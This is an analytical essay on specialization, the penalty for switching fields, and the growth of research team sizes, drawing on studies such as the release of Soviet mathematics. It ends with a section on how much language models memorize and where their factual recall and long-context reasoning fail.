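COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to change topics even if their old work was going well. Nobody had studied the disease before 2020, yet by May of that year it was the subject of 4.5% of new scientific papers. The median pivot was 0.82 for COVID-19 papers and 0.60 for other papers that year. Because papers from 2020 had little time to collect citations, the team judged each by how often its journal had published hits in the past. COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals overall, as expected given the worldwide demand for answers, but those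 with larger pivots appeared in weaker journals. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse on average than papers on other subjects with median or smaller pivots.

Newcomers to pandemic research had only weeks to learn what specialists in infectious disease had learned over years. Their experience is good evidence that switching fields suddenly puts researchers at a disadvantage, but weaker evidence about researchers who take two years to prepare.

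### Whether newcomers get a fair hearing

Citations measure how other researchers respond to a paper, and that response depends partly on who wrote it. A newcomer has no reputation in the field, knows few people who might cite the work and may not write in the style its journals expect. The penalty could therefore partly reflect bias against outsiders rather than weaker work.

Hill and colleagues checked this by comparing papers that the same person published in the same journal at about the same time. The penalty was about 28% less steep, which suggests that the change of audience accounts for some of it. The penalty also appeared in judgements from outside the research community. Inventors' patents were 43% less likely to cite papers with the largest pivots than papers with the smallest. Changes in companies' share prices when they received patents implied that patents with the largest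 pivots were worth 29% less than those with the smallest. The penalty was nearly as large for researchers at the start of their careers, who have little reputation to lose, as for established ones.

These checks make it unlikely that reputation explains everything, but the author's name was visible in all of them. Readers of a single journal still know who is new to a subject, and the COVID-19 test relied entirely on decisions by editors and reviewers.

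The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) raises other concerns, including the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer and the use of journals in place of fields. The use of journals is probably the least serious, since Hill and colleagues got similar results with broader field categories. Timing is harder to dismiss. Suppose a chemist moves into biology and writes a weak first paper, then three excellent ones. The first counts as a large pivot, but the later ones count as smaller and smaller pivots because biology journals are now part of the chemist's record. The measure would then link the weak paper to pivoting and the excellent ones to staying put, even though all four came from the same move. Hill and colleagues leave open whether someone whose first attempt fails should persist.

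An opinion piece in Undark (2025) defends part of the penalty for changing fields. A cell biologist who wants to contribute to linguistics has to learn that discipline's history and methods, and the writer thinks this should be hard. A *Nature* editorial, summarised by Academica, argues instead that science should encourage and reward people who explore new fields. The two positions are compatible if the penalty comes partly from bias against outsiders and partly from their lack of knowledge, since rewards and fairer reviewing could reduce only the bias.

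### When specialists outperform generalists

Theoretical mathematics needs no laboratory and little equipment, so it is a good field for studying the effects of knowledge itself. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili) followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. After the Soviet collapse, they suddenly gained access to a large body of previously secret mathematics, much more of it in some subfields than in others.

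The study divided theoretical mathematics into 33 subfields. Specialists had published in only one of them during the 1980s. Generalists were the tenth of mathematicians whose papers were most spread out, measured by

1 − √(Σ s²),

where s is the share of a person's papers in each subfield. Someone who published half their papers in one subfield and half in another would score 0.29, just enough to count as a generalist. These generalists were therefore broad only by the standards of mathematics.

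In the subfields where Soviet work had added little, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to generalists' after 1989, counting each paper as one plus its later citations. In the subfields where Soviet work had added most, the estimates imply that specialists' output rose by about 43% relative to generalists'. Generalists in these fast-moving subfields also fell 37% behind generalists elsewhere. Immigration by Soviet mathematicians doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were the same in Japan, where there is no record of such immigration.

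Whether a researcher benefits from specializing depends partly on how quickly the field is changing. When a subfield suddenly has much more to learn, a specialist can spend all their working hours catching up, while a generalist has to keep up with other subjects too. In a quiet subfield, specialists have already tried most of the promising combinations of ideas, so a generalist can contribute ideas from other fields.

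Specialists have advantages beyond having read more. Teodoridis and colleagues cite experiments in which expert physicists sorted problems by the principles behind them, while novices sorted them by surface features. But experience can also make people's thinking rigid. In a 1942 experiment, the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which they could solve by the same method. He then gave them puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. None of them found it, compared with over 60% of a group he had warned to be careful.

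Some of the generalists' losses may have come from competition for collaborators. In the fast-moving subfields, specialists gained collaborators while generalists lost them. A generalist with an equally good idea might have done worse because potential co-authors were working with someone else.

Whether specialization helps also depends on how success is measured. Risha and colleagues found that, among teams whose members came from different fields, teams of generalists were 31% more likely than teams of specialists to write highly disruptive papers, which later authors cite without citing the work those papers built on. The comparison adjusted for team size, year and career age, but it can't show that breadth caused the difference because people choose their own teammates and problems. It does suggest that bringing narrow experts together may not fully make up for each person's lack of breadth.

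### Using tools without understanding them

Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that people specialize but denies that this slows discovery. He points out that researchers can buy tools they could not make themselves. A software entrepreneur can start a company without learning how to design a chip, because the laptop already has one. Scientists likewise use electron microscopes, supercomputers and protein synthesizers without knowing how to build them. Specialists build better tools than generalists would, and trade lets people who know nothing of the engineering benefit from them.

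In the example of the learner with 12,000 hours, reaching the frontier of two fields is impossible if each takes 12,000 hours. But if tools halve what a newcomer has to learn, each field takes 6,000 hours and the learner can reach both frontiers again. Tabarrok is right that tools can ease the burden even while total knowledge grows.

But only some knowledge can go into a tool. A procedure is easiest to package if it works the same way every time and the user can check the result without knowing how the machine produced it. A calculator packages arithmetic this way, and a DNA sequencer packages much of the work of reading genes. The judgement needed to choose a question, or to notice that a tool's assumptions don't fit the case at hand, is much harder to package. Microscopists once described folded membranes inside bacteria, called mesosomes, which turned out to be largely a product of the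 chemicals used to prepare the samples. Even with an excellent microscope, they had to know something about how preparation changes a cell to recognize the mistake. Tacit knowledge is also hard to package until someone turns it into explicit steps.

Newcomers to a field can usually buy the same instruments and software as everyone else in it, yet the pivot penalty has grown since the 1970s, so better tools have evidently not closed the gap between newcomers and insiders. This doesn't refute Tabarrok, because tools could have made both groups more productive without narrowing that gap. His argument is a good reply to the claim that specialization must slow science down, but it doesn't explain why solo inventors switch fields less often than they used to.

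### Which narrowness would disappear

A researcher with broad recall would mostly not have to choose between one field and three, because they would already know the published results of all three. They should also avoid much of the pivot penalty, since papers with large pivots seem to lack the conventional knowledge they would have. They would still be at a disadvantage in a new field if they had no reputation there.

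Some narrowness comes from the way institutions hand out money and jobs. Jones warns that funding agencies and tenure systems that favour narrow work will encourage more of it. Hill and colleagues found that grant-supported papers tend to stay close to the researchers' earlier work, though this is partly because a grant pays for a planned project. Better recall among researchers would leave these incentives in place, but the incentives are partly a workaround for the limits of reviewers' knowledge. The National Institutes of Health assesses proposals in panels that each cover a tightly defined area, because reviewers also have time to master only a small part of science. Reviewers with broad recall could judge broader proposals.

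Hard problems also require focus, however much a researcher knows. A biologist who has spent three years breeding a strain of mice would lose most of the benefit of that work by moving to another question, even if she knew many fields. A mathematician working on a long proof may have to try and abandon many approaches that no published paper describes. Researchers would also mostly still rely on tools made by others, since a person who knew exactly how to build an electron microscope would rather buy one than spend years making it.

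It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a researcher stays with one problem because it is hard or because they lack knowledge that exists elsewhere. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a question about how organised sets become disorganised. As Teodoridis and colleagues relate, he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then, around 1990, a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Secrecy rather than limited memory had kept that work from him, but accessible papers he hadn't read could have left him stuck too. If nobody had done the work, he would have had to do it himself, and knowing every published paper would have helped him much less.

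## Why research teams have grown

If researchers have become more specialized, they should collaborate more, and they do in almost every field. Benjamin Jones, with Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi, counted authors on about 20 million journal articles published since 1955 and inventors on 2.1 million US patents. In his 2010 review, Jones reports that average team size grew by 15% to 20% per decade. Teams grew in 170 of 171 subfields of science and engineering and in all 54 subfields of the social sciences. By 2005, more than 80% of papers in science and engineering had at least two authors, as did more than half of those in the social sciences.

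In some fields, teams have grown faster than that.

| Field | Average authors per paper, earlier | Average authors per paper, later | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 2.48 (1975–79) | 6.38 (2020–23) | 24% |
| Computer science | 2.6 (2000) | 4.6 (2024) | 27% |
| Astronomy | about 1 (1960) | about 10 (2025) | about 40% |

The biomedical figures come from the National Library of Medicine's *Number of Authors per MEDLINE®/PubMed® Citation*, those for computer science from *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), and those for astronomy from *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026). Between late 1983 and 1999, the library limited how many authors it recorded per paper, but both periods in the table fall outside those years.

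A small increase in the number of very large collaborations can raise the average team size. In the six fields covered by *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026), the share of papers with more than 20 authors rose from 0.41% in 2010–14 to 0.97% in 2023–25. If the extra papers had 100 authors each, they would add about half an author to the overall average. But ordinary papers have changed too. Single-author work fell from 21.4% of the Scopus index in 2001 to 10.8% in 2017, according to Times Higher Education. Matsui (2026) reports in *Return of the solo author* that the long rise in average team size has flattened in most fields since late 2022.

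### Why joint papers collect more citations

Papers by teams are cited more than papers by single authors. Among science and engineering papers published between 1995 and 2005, team papers had received an average of 11.95 citations by 2007, compared with 4.55 for solo papers. About 1.2% of the team papers had reached 100 citations, compared with 0.3% of the solo papers. The gap was about as large in the social sciences but much smaller for patents, where teams averaged 18% more citations. The team advantage persists when self-citations are excluded. Jones adds that it has grown over time, and that solo authors were ahead in a number of fields in the 1950s.

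These averages combine fields that differ in both citation rates and how common teams are. Suppose medical papers get 12 citations each and mathematics papers get 4, regardless of team size, and that teams write 90% of the medical papers but only 40% of the mathematical ones. With equal numbers of papers from each field, team papers would average 9.5 citations and solo papers 5.1, even though teams had no advantage in either field. Jones found that team papers also get more citations within nearly all subfields, so the mix of fields can't be the whole explanation.

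Within a field, researchers choose which projects to work on with others. Someone with a promising idea can recruit collaborators, and may write up a minor one alone. Well-known scientists attract partners and citations, and a large grant pays for extra staff and a more ambitious project. Five authors also have more colleagues who might cite the paper than one author does. Any of these would give teams more citations even if working together did not improve the research. A fair test would assign similar projects at random to individuals and teams.

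*Over a Century of Economics Research Collaboration* (Chen, Qiao and Zhang, 2025) presents larger teams' growing share of highly cited economics papers as a key benefit of collaboration. But economics teams have grown in general, so larger teams have also written more of the papers that nobody cites. The trend is evidence of a benefit only if larger teams' share of highly cited papers has risen faster than their share of all papers.

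Even if joint papers are better than solo papers, each researcher could be achieving less. A four-author paper with the average 11.95 citations has about three per author, fewer than the solo author's 4.55. This comparison is a little unfair to teams, because many co-authors do far less work than a solo author would.

### The release of Soviet mathematics

The best causal evidence that growing knowledge enlarges teams comes from the release of Soviet mathematics around 1990. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis asked whether teams grew more in the subfields where mathematicians suddenly had more to learn.

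Agrawal and colleagues took papers in theoretical mathematics from 1970 to 2010 and removed any with a Soviet author. Soviet mathematicians became free to work with foreigners during this period, which would have enlarged teams even if nobody had learned anything new. That left 563,462 papers in 33 subfields. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, had already ranked the subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the bottom three (geometry, manifolds and commutative rings).

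| Subfields | Authors per paper before 1990 | Authors per paper after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviets strong | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviets weak | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew in both groups, so something other than Soviet mathematics must have been at work too. The second group gives an estimate of how much teams in the first would have grown anyway. Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, so teams grew about 8% more where the Soviets had been strong. A regression gives the same answer:

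log(authors) = β(S × A) + subfield effect + year effect + error,

where S is 1 for a subfield in which the Soviets were strong and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 after 1990 and 0 before. The subfield effects absorb lasting differences between subfields, and the year effects absorb changes that reached all of them, such as the spread of email. What remains is β, the extra growth, which came to 0.078, or about 8%.

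The timing mostly supports a causal reading. The difference between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and began to widen only then, which rules out a trend that was already under way. The change took about eight years to become statistically significant, and the difference kept growing until 2010. A slow response makes sense if new cohorts of mathematicians had to train and find partners, but it also leaves more time for something unrelated to have affected only one group.

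The size of the estimate depends on which subfields are compared. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three subfields with all the others, the extra growth fell to about 5%, and with the top ten it was about 4%. When they used each subfield's exact place in the ranking, the estimate was still positive but no larger than its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero. The main comparison includes 133,497 papers but only six subfields. A change of fashion in one large subfield could therefore produce a result that looks precise because it rests on so many papers.

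Other evidence fits the idea that mathematicians were responding to new knowledge. In a sample of 1,012 papers from leading journals, citations of Soviet work rose more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong, and papers with larger teams accounted for most of that rise. Mathematicians in those subfields also became more specialized. The number of narrow subject categories they had published in over the previous five years fell by 7% relative to mathematicians in the other group. Among people five years into their careers, the relative fall was 6%.

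Among the same individuals followed over time, however, the fall was only about 1%. So most of the narrowing came from a change in who was publishing rather than from established mathematicians giving up subjects. This is consistent with Jones's theory, because people mostly choose how broad to be while they are training. Alternatively, broad mathematicians may have left these subfields.

### Competition from émigrés

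Along with the papers, more than 1,000 mathematicians left the Soviet Union, many of them for the United States. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet research became less productive, and that weaker ones were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. Mathematicians worried about their jobs might have collaborated to get their names on more papers. If so, competition would have made teams grow even if nobody needed help with the new mathematics.

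To separate the two explanations, Agrawal and colleagues looked at journals based in Japan, a country with no recorded influx of émigrés. Teams publishing in them grew about 7% more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong than in other subfields. In the journals without an international ranking, which foreign authors had less reason to use, the difference was about 10%, based on only 1,237 papers. The test that used the full ranking of subfields by Soviet strength also succeeded in Japan, though it had failed in the worldwide data.

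This makes competition for jobs a poor explanation, but mathematicians also compete for space in journals. Borjas and Doran point out that this competition could affect countries with few émigrés, because mathematicians who stayed in the former Soviet Union had also begun publishing internationally. A Japanese mathematician might have found it harder to get into foreign journals without ever meeting an émigré. Agrawal and colleagues accept that they can't definitively rule out a role for competition. But it would be harder to explain through competition why authors also became more specialized and cited more Soviet work, so new knowledge probably caused at least part of the 8%.

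Even if all of the extra 8% is counted, most of the growth in teams remains unexplained. Agrawal and colleagues divide that 8% by the total growth of 33% and get 24%. Measured in authors, the share is 30%. If teams in the first group had grown only as fast as those in the second, they would have reached 1.65 authors instead of 1.78, so the shock accounts for 0.13 of the 0.44 authors added. On either calculation, at least two-thirds of the rise had other causes or came from the ordinary growth of knowledge, which affected both groups.

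It is also uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere. Mathematicians who meet new results a few at a time may absorb them without new collaborators, so a sudden release of results could enlarge teams more than gradual growth would. Mathematics also had the smallest teams of 12 fields in 1981. In fields that depend on expensive machines, growing knowledge may explain a smaller share of the rise in team size.

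### Other reasons for longer author lists

The most obvious rival explanation is cheaper communication. Email, phone calls and flights make it easier to work with someone in another city. They became cheaper for mathematicians in every subfield, so they can't easily explain the extra 8%, but they could explain much of the 23% growth in the other group. They might also explain specialization, because a person who can easily find a partner has less reason to learn a second field. Better communication could therefore make researchers narrower and teams larger even if people didn't have to learn any more than before. That makes the simultaneous rise of the two trends weaker evidence for Jones's theory than it first seems, and the Soviet test more important.

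Costly equipment explains the growth of teams well in some fields, but teamwork has also increased in fields that need little equipment. Physicists who need a particle accelerator have to share one, and in American universities in the 1980s and 1990s, team size grew fastest in physics and astronomy. Mathematics was at or near the bottom. Mathematicians need little equipment, yet the share of their papers written by teams rose from 19% to 57% over the second half of the twentieth century. Social scientists, who usually work without large machines, also moved towards teamwork in every subfield.

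Authorship norms may also have changed. A technician or adviser whom authors once thanked in a footnote may now be listed as an author, which lengthens the list without any change in how people work. Patents offer a partial check, because US law reserves the title of inventor for people who helped conceive the invention. Jones reports that patent teams have grown by 1.1% a year since 1975, or about 12% per decade. Generous crediting can't easily explain that growth, but it could account for some of the gap between that rate and his overall figure of 15% to 20% per decade.

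Researchers under pressure to publish can also use teams to spread risk. Suppose two people each have a project with a 50% chance of yielding a paper. If they share both projects instead of working separately, each person's chance of ending up with no paper falls from 50% to 25%, with the same total work. Sharing benefits both as long as employers count a joint paper as more than half a solo one.

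Astronomers' output fits this pattern. In the nineteenth century, they published more than two papers a year per author, nearly all of them alone. By 2025, the number of papers divided by the number of authors had fallen to 0.3, but each paper had about 10 authors, so the average author still appeared on about three papers a year. Shared telescopes and risk-spreading would both increase the number of authors per paper without reducing the number of papers each author appears on, so these figures are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

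Finally, teams may have grown because the remaining problems are bigger. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, notes that pairs of researchers announced many of the field's early discoveries. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley modelled the nerve impulse, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel linked neurons to visual perception. Their questions were simple enough for two people to answer. If researchers have answered most such questions, idea depletion alone would enlarge teams, because the questions left would need more hours and equipment however much each person knew.

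These causes can all operate at once, and how much each contributes probably differs by field. The Soviet test is good evidence that growing knowledge is one of them, but it does not show that growing knowledge explains the whole rise in team size.

### What each extra person contributes

Many journals now ask authors to declare who did what, using a standard list of 14 roles. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, group these roles into ideas; data and coding; carrying out the research; writing; funding and resources; and coordination. Some authors contribute money, samples or administration, which their colleagues could not have supplied by reading more. Separating five things that a team does helps show how much of teamwork is a workaround for limited memory.

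Teamwork pools expertise. A geneticist who doesn't know enough statistics works with a statistician, and together they know what neither could learn in the time available. Jones's theory describes this function, which is the only one of the five that responds directly to limited memory. A geneticist with broad recall would already know the published statistical methods, but she might still want the statistician's judgement about messy data, since some of that judgement is tacit.

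Teams also supply more working hours. A project that needs 10,000 hours takes one person about five years and five people about one year. Perfect memory would save the time spent looking things up, but someone would still have to interview patients or label images. This need for teams comes from a different human limit, the length of the working day, and would disappear only for a researcher who could do all the work fast enough alone.

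Access to instruments and materials depends even less on memory. A hospital may have the patients for a trial, and another laboratory may have the only suitable microscope. A researcher who knows how the microscope works still needs access to it. The owners could sell access instead of asking for authorship, which would shorten the author list, but the research would still depend on their equipment and the people who run it.

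These first three functions also interact, because one person can serve several of them. Let K be the number of areas a project draws on and k the number each researcher knows. Let H be the hours of work it requires before its deadline and h the hours each person can give, and let m be the number of people needed to run the equipment. The smallest workable team is then roughly

n = max(K/k, H/h, m).

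Suppose a project draws on 12 areas and each researcher knows two, so it needs six people to cover the expertise. It also needs four people to finish on time and three to run the equipment. The same people can do all of this, so the smallest possible team is six. If one researcher could remember all 12 areas, the team could shrink only to four, because the work would still take as many hours. If the work had required eight people to finish on time, better memory would not have changed the team's size. Better memory should therefore reduce team size more in theoretical mathematics, where expertise probably sets the minimum more often, than in observational astronomy.

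A fourth function of teams is catching errors. A colleague may notice that a result contradicts an older paper, and broad recall would help one person notice this alone. But people also mistype numbers, mislabel samples and overlook flaws in arguments they want to believe. Knowing more papers does little to prevent or catch these mistakes, so a second reader would still provide most of the benefit they do now.

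In principle, extra readers make it much more likely that a team will catch an error. If each reader has a 30% chance of spotting a given error, independently of the others, four readers have a 76% chance of catching it. But a team of specialists may have only one person who understands each part of the work. If only the statistician understands the model, the chance of catching an error in it stays at 30% or below. The division of knowledge that makes such a team useful also makes it harder for members to check each other's work. Researchers with broad recall might do better because each could read the whole paper critically.

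The fifth function, bringing independent views, has little to do with how much anyone knows. When several people estimate the same quantity, their errors partly cancel out. If each estimate has error variance σ² and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n estimates is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Averaging the estimates of five people whose errors are unrelated cuts the variance to a fifth of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more people can never bring it below half. A person who remembered everything would still have one set of habits and assumptions, so asking that person five times would not be like asking five people. Broad recall could even make averaging less effective, because researchers who had all absorbed the same literature might share its errors, whereas specialists who have read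 different things tend to make different mistakes.

### What larger teams lose

Working together takes time. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of 20 has 190. Large teams avoid most of these conversations by appointing leaders and dividing into groups, but the leaders then spend their time managing. Specialists from different fields also have to explain terms that colleagues in their own field would already know. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* connects the problem to research on diminishing returns to team size, starting with Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling on a rope together each pulled less hard as the group grew.

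Credit is hard to divide fairly. If employers give each of four authors a quarter of the credit, a researcher who does most of the work has a reason to work alone, even when partners would improve the result. If every author gets full credit, no one loses any when a name is added, and author lists fill up with people who did little. Jones warns that prizes for individuals can cause disputes over credit and discourage teamwork. Responsibility is also diluted. The neuroscientist J. Anthony Movshon told The Transmitter that it was becoming "very hard to establish whose work you're actually reading".

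Larger teams may also do a different kind of research. Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams more often produced work that turned attention away from what came before, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Their measure looks at later papers and asks what they cite:

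D = (i − j)/(i + j + k),

where i is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite the references but not the work. A score of 1 means that the work has completely displaced its sources, and −1 means that everyone who cites it cites its sources as well. According to Scientific American, disruptiveness fell steeply as teams grew from one member to 50, and differences in topic or research design did not explain the fall.

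Later critics of the measure have focused on its sensitivity to reference lists. Suppose 20 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both the paper and at least one reference, and 70 cite only its references. The score is (20 − 10)/100, or 0.1. Suppose the paper had also cited ten popular papers. Five of the 20 might cite one of those as well, and so might another 200 papers that never cite the original. The score would then be (15 − 15)/300, or zero, although the idea and its readers are the same. If large teams write longer reference lists, they will look less disruptive for this reason alone. Missing data can inflate scores, because a paper whose references are absent from the database scores the maximum of 1 as soon as anyone cites it.

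Even if the finding is correct, team size may not be the cause. *The prevalence, impact, and nature of big team science*, an analysis of more than 29 million papers, likewise finds that very large teams generally build on existing lines of research, and that their papers tend to be unusually well cited. Teams that large usually form when a question is already clear and answering it takes a great deal of work. Thousands of physicists searched for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964, and later papers about it cite the theory along with the discovery. Those citations to the theory lower the discovery's score on the measure, but a smaller team could not have built and run the experiment.

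## What an AI model remembers and where its recall fails

No researcher with unlimited memory exists. Language models come closest, but their memory has its own limits.

A language model is a program that works with text using numbers called weights, which are random at the start of training. In each training step, the model processes a passage and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of these steps, the weights contain a great deal of grammar and factual knowledge, because both help with prediction.

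*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, or 39,000 times the 286 million words a researcher could read in a career. Much of this text has nothing to do with science, but even if only one word in a thousand came from research papers, the model would have processed as much of them as a researcher could read in 39 careers.

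### Paying for training once

Anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them like any other file, and the copy can do everything the original can. If training costs F and running each of n copies costs c, the average cost per copy is

F/n + c.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, puts the cost of training a model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens at roughly $100,000, or $100 per copy when spread over 1,000 copies. A thousand doctoral students who each take six years to learn a field need 6,000 years in total, and the next thousand will need as many again. The strongest models cost far more to train, but their developers can spread the cost over many more copies.

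In Jones's theory, every new researcher has to learn what is already known to reach the frontier of a field, so the total effort spent learning depends on both how much there is to know and how many people must learn it. When a trained model is copied, that effort depends only on how much there is to know. A growing literature still makes training more expensive, but the copies don't each have to spend years of their working lives learning it.

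A model's stored knowledge stops at a fixed date, so the developer does have to keep paying for new training. According to Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data ended in January 2026 and the model was released in June, so its knowledge was already about five months out of date. Anthropic plans to keep it available until at least June 2027, when its stored knowledge will be 17 months old.

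### Weights, context and search

The weights are a model's long-term memory. Its context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Claude Fable 5's window holds 1 million tokens, or about 94 articles of 8,000 words, which is more than any person can keep in mind word for word. But reading those articles doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation starts without them.

Search tools provide a third source of knowledge. The model writes a query, and the tool puts the text it finds into the context window. This gives the model access to papers that appeared after its training ended, or that left little trace in its weights. The model can still miss a relevant paper if it doesn't search, or if the paper uses unfamiliar terms.

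Reading this way is cheap. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of $10 per million input tokens for the model, which was released in 2026. At that price, having the model read a whole career's reading would cost about $3,800. But the text would fill a million-token window about 380 times, and the model would lose what it had read each time the window was refilled, unless it had saved notes.

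### How much the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of weights by training small models, with between about 80,000 and 6.9 million weights each, on random sequences. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The amount memorized is

M = H(X) − H(X | θ),

where H(X) is the number of bits needed to describe the data, and H(X | θ) is the number still needed by someone who has the trained model. If a dataset takes 100 million bits to describe without the model and 75 million with it, the model has stored 25 million. As the datasets grew, M rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, and the average across models was about 3.6 bits per weight.

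At that rate, the model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, while its training text took up about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that far, so the model must lose most of the detail in what it processes. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity filled up, then kept less about each passage and more of the patterns that passages share.

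The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to models that had to memorize random labels and got about 0.8 bits per weight. The amount stored also depends on repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

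A model's recall of science is probably limited more by how seldom findings are repeated in its training text than by storage space. A career's reading comes to about 1.7 gigabytes of plain text. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1.6 trillion weights could store 400 gigabytes, enough for the full text of more than 200 careers' reading, or of dozens if other things took up most of the space. But most papers get few citations and little discussion, so their findings appear in the training text a handful of times rather than hundreds.

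### Rare facts and invented answers

Tests of recall show the same dependence on how common a fact is. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They checked 8,913 references and scored them from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 of the models, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ),

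where P is the number of weights, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The estimates were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β. Dividing β by α shows how a larger model can make up for a rarer topic. If a topic has a tenth as many papers, a model needs about 10^(0.46/1.48), or twice, as many weights to recall it equally well.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights. It scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the second topic, and they recommend using search for such topics instead.

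The comparison is somewhat unfair because ten references on climate change can be the ten most famous, while ten on rural dropout make up almost a third of everything published on the subject. A human expert would find the second request harder too. Model size and topic frequency also explain only about 60% of the variation in scores. But the references that models got right fit the same pattern, with the larger model recalling less-cited papers. The median paper that an 8-billion-weight Llama model recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for a version with 405 billion weights.

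Better training methods don't seem to help models much with recalling facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Newer models reason better than older ones of the same size, but Li found no clear sign, among 100 models with public weights, that newer ones recalled more facts for their size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights could not reliably name the subfield and one real work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations.

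A model's recall from its weights is least reliable for obscure papers, which is a serious gap for a researcher who is supposed to know other fields. Specialists are likely to hear about a famous result from a neighbouring field anyway, so broad recall would add most by covering the obscure papers.

A model that doesn't remember a fact may make one up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalize a model for declining to answer. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. It declines or only partly answers the other 9% or so, which means that when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

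When two Gemini 4 models don't give a correct answer, they give a wrong one only 4% of the time. The figure is 8% for LFM3-1.7B, which has just 1.7 billion weights, so a model can be good at declining to answer without knowing much. Research needs models that both know facts and decline when they don't. A wrong fact can send a project in the wrong direction, but if a model admits a gap, it or its user can search for the answer.

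### Accuracy in long texts

Putting a paper into the context window avoids the problem of rare facts, provided the model can find what it needs there. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Models have since improved quickly at finding passages. In one test, eight similar requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must give the response to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5% at 1 million tokens, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to 1 million tokens. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% in that range.

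Reasoning about what is in a long text remains harder than finding it. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested whether models could reason about networks of real-world facts buried in long inputs. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy was 71% at 200,000 tokens and 60% at 922,000, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant, and GPT-5.6 Luna was wrong more than half the time even with the shortest input, so length may not have been the main difficulty.

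Some models also use information less well when it is in the middle of a text. *General Decision Models* (2026) found this with inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens in DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model designed to choose between fixed options. On another set of documents, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at about 20,000. A person reading a long report may also lose track of the middle, but can usually tell which parts they skimmed.

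### Joining two facts

A model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on facts about 100,000 invented people, each with a biography, a friend and an enemy. The models answered questions such as "When was X born?" with 97% accuracy. They were right about 1% of the time when asked "When was Y's friend born?", although they had memorized who the friend was and when the friend was born.

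Karmim and colleagues then added training text that linked the facts for some of the people, in nine formats. Accuracy on new linked questions about those people rose to 76% at most. For people who had never appeared in linked text, it stayed near 1% in every format. The models had apparently learned particular connections instead of a general method for making them. These models had fewer than a billion weights, and *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) likewise reports that such models learn to combine stored facts only for some entities.

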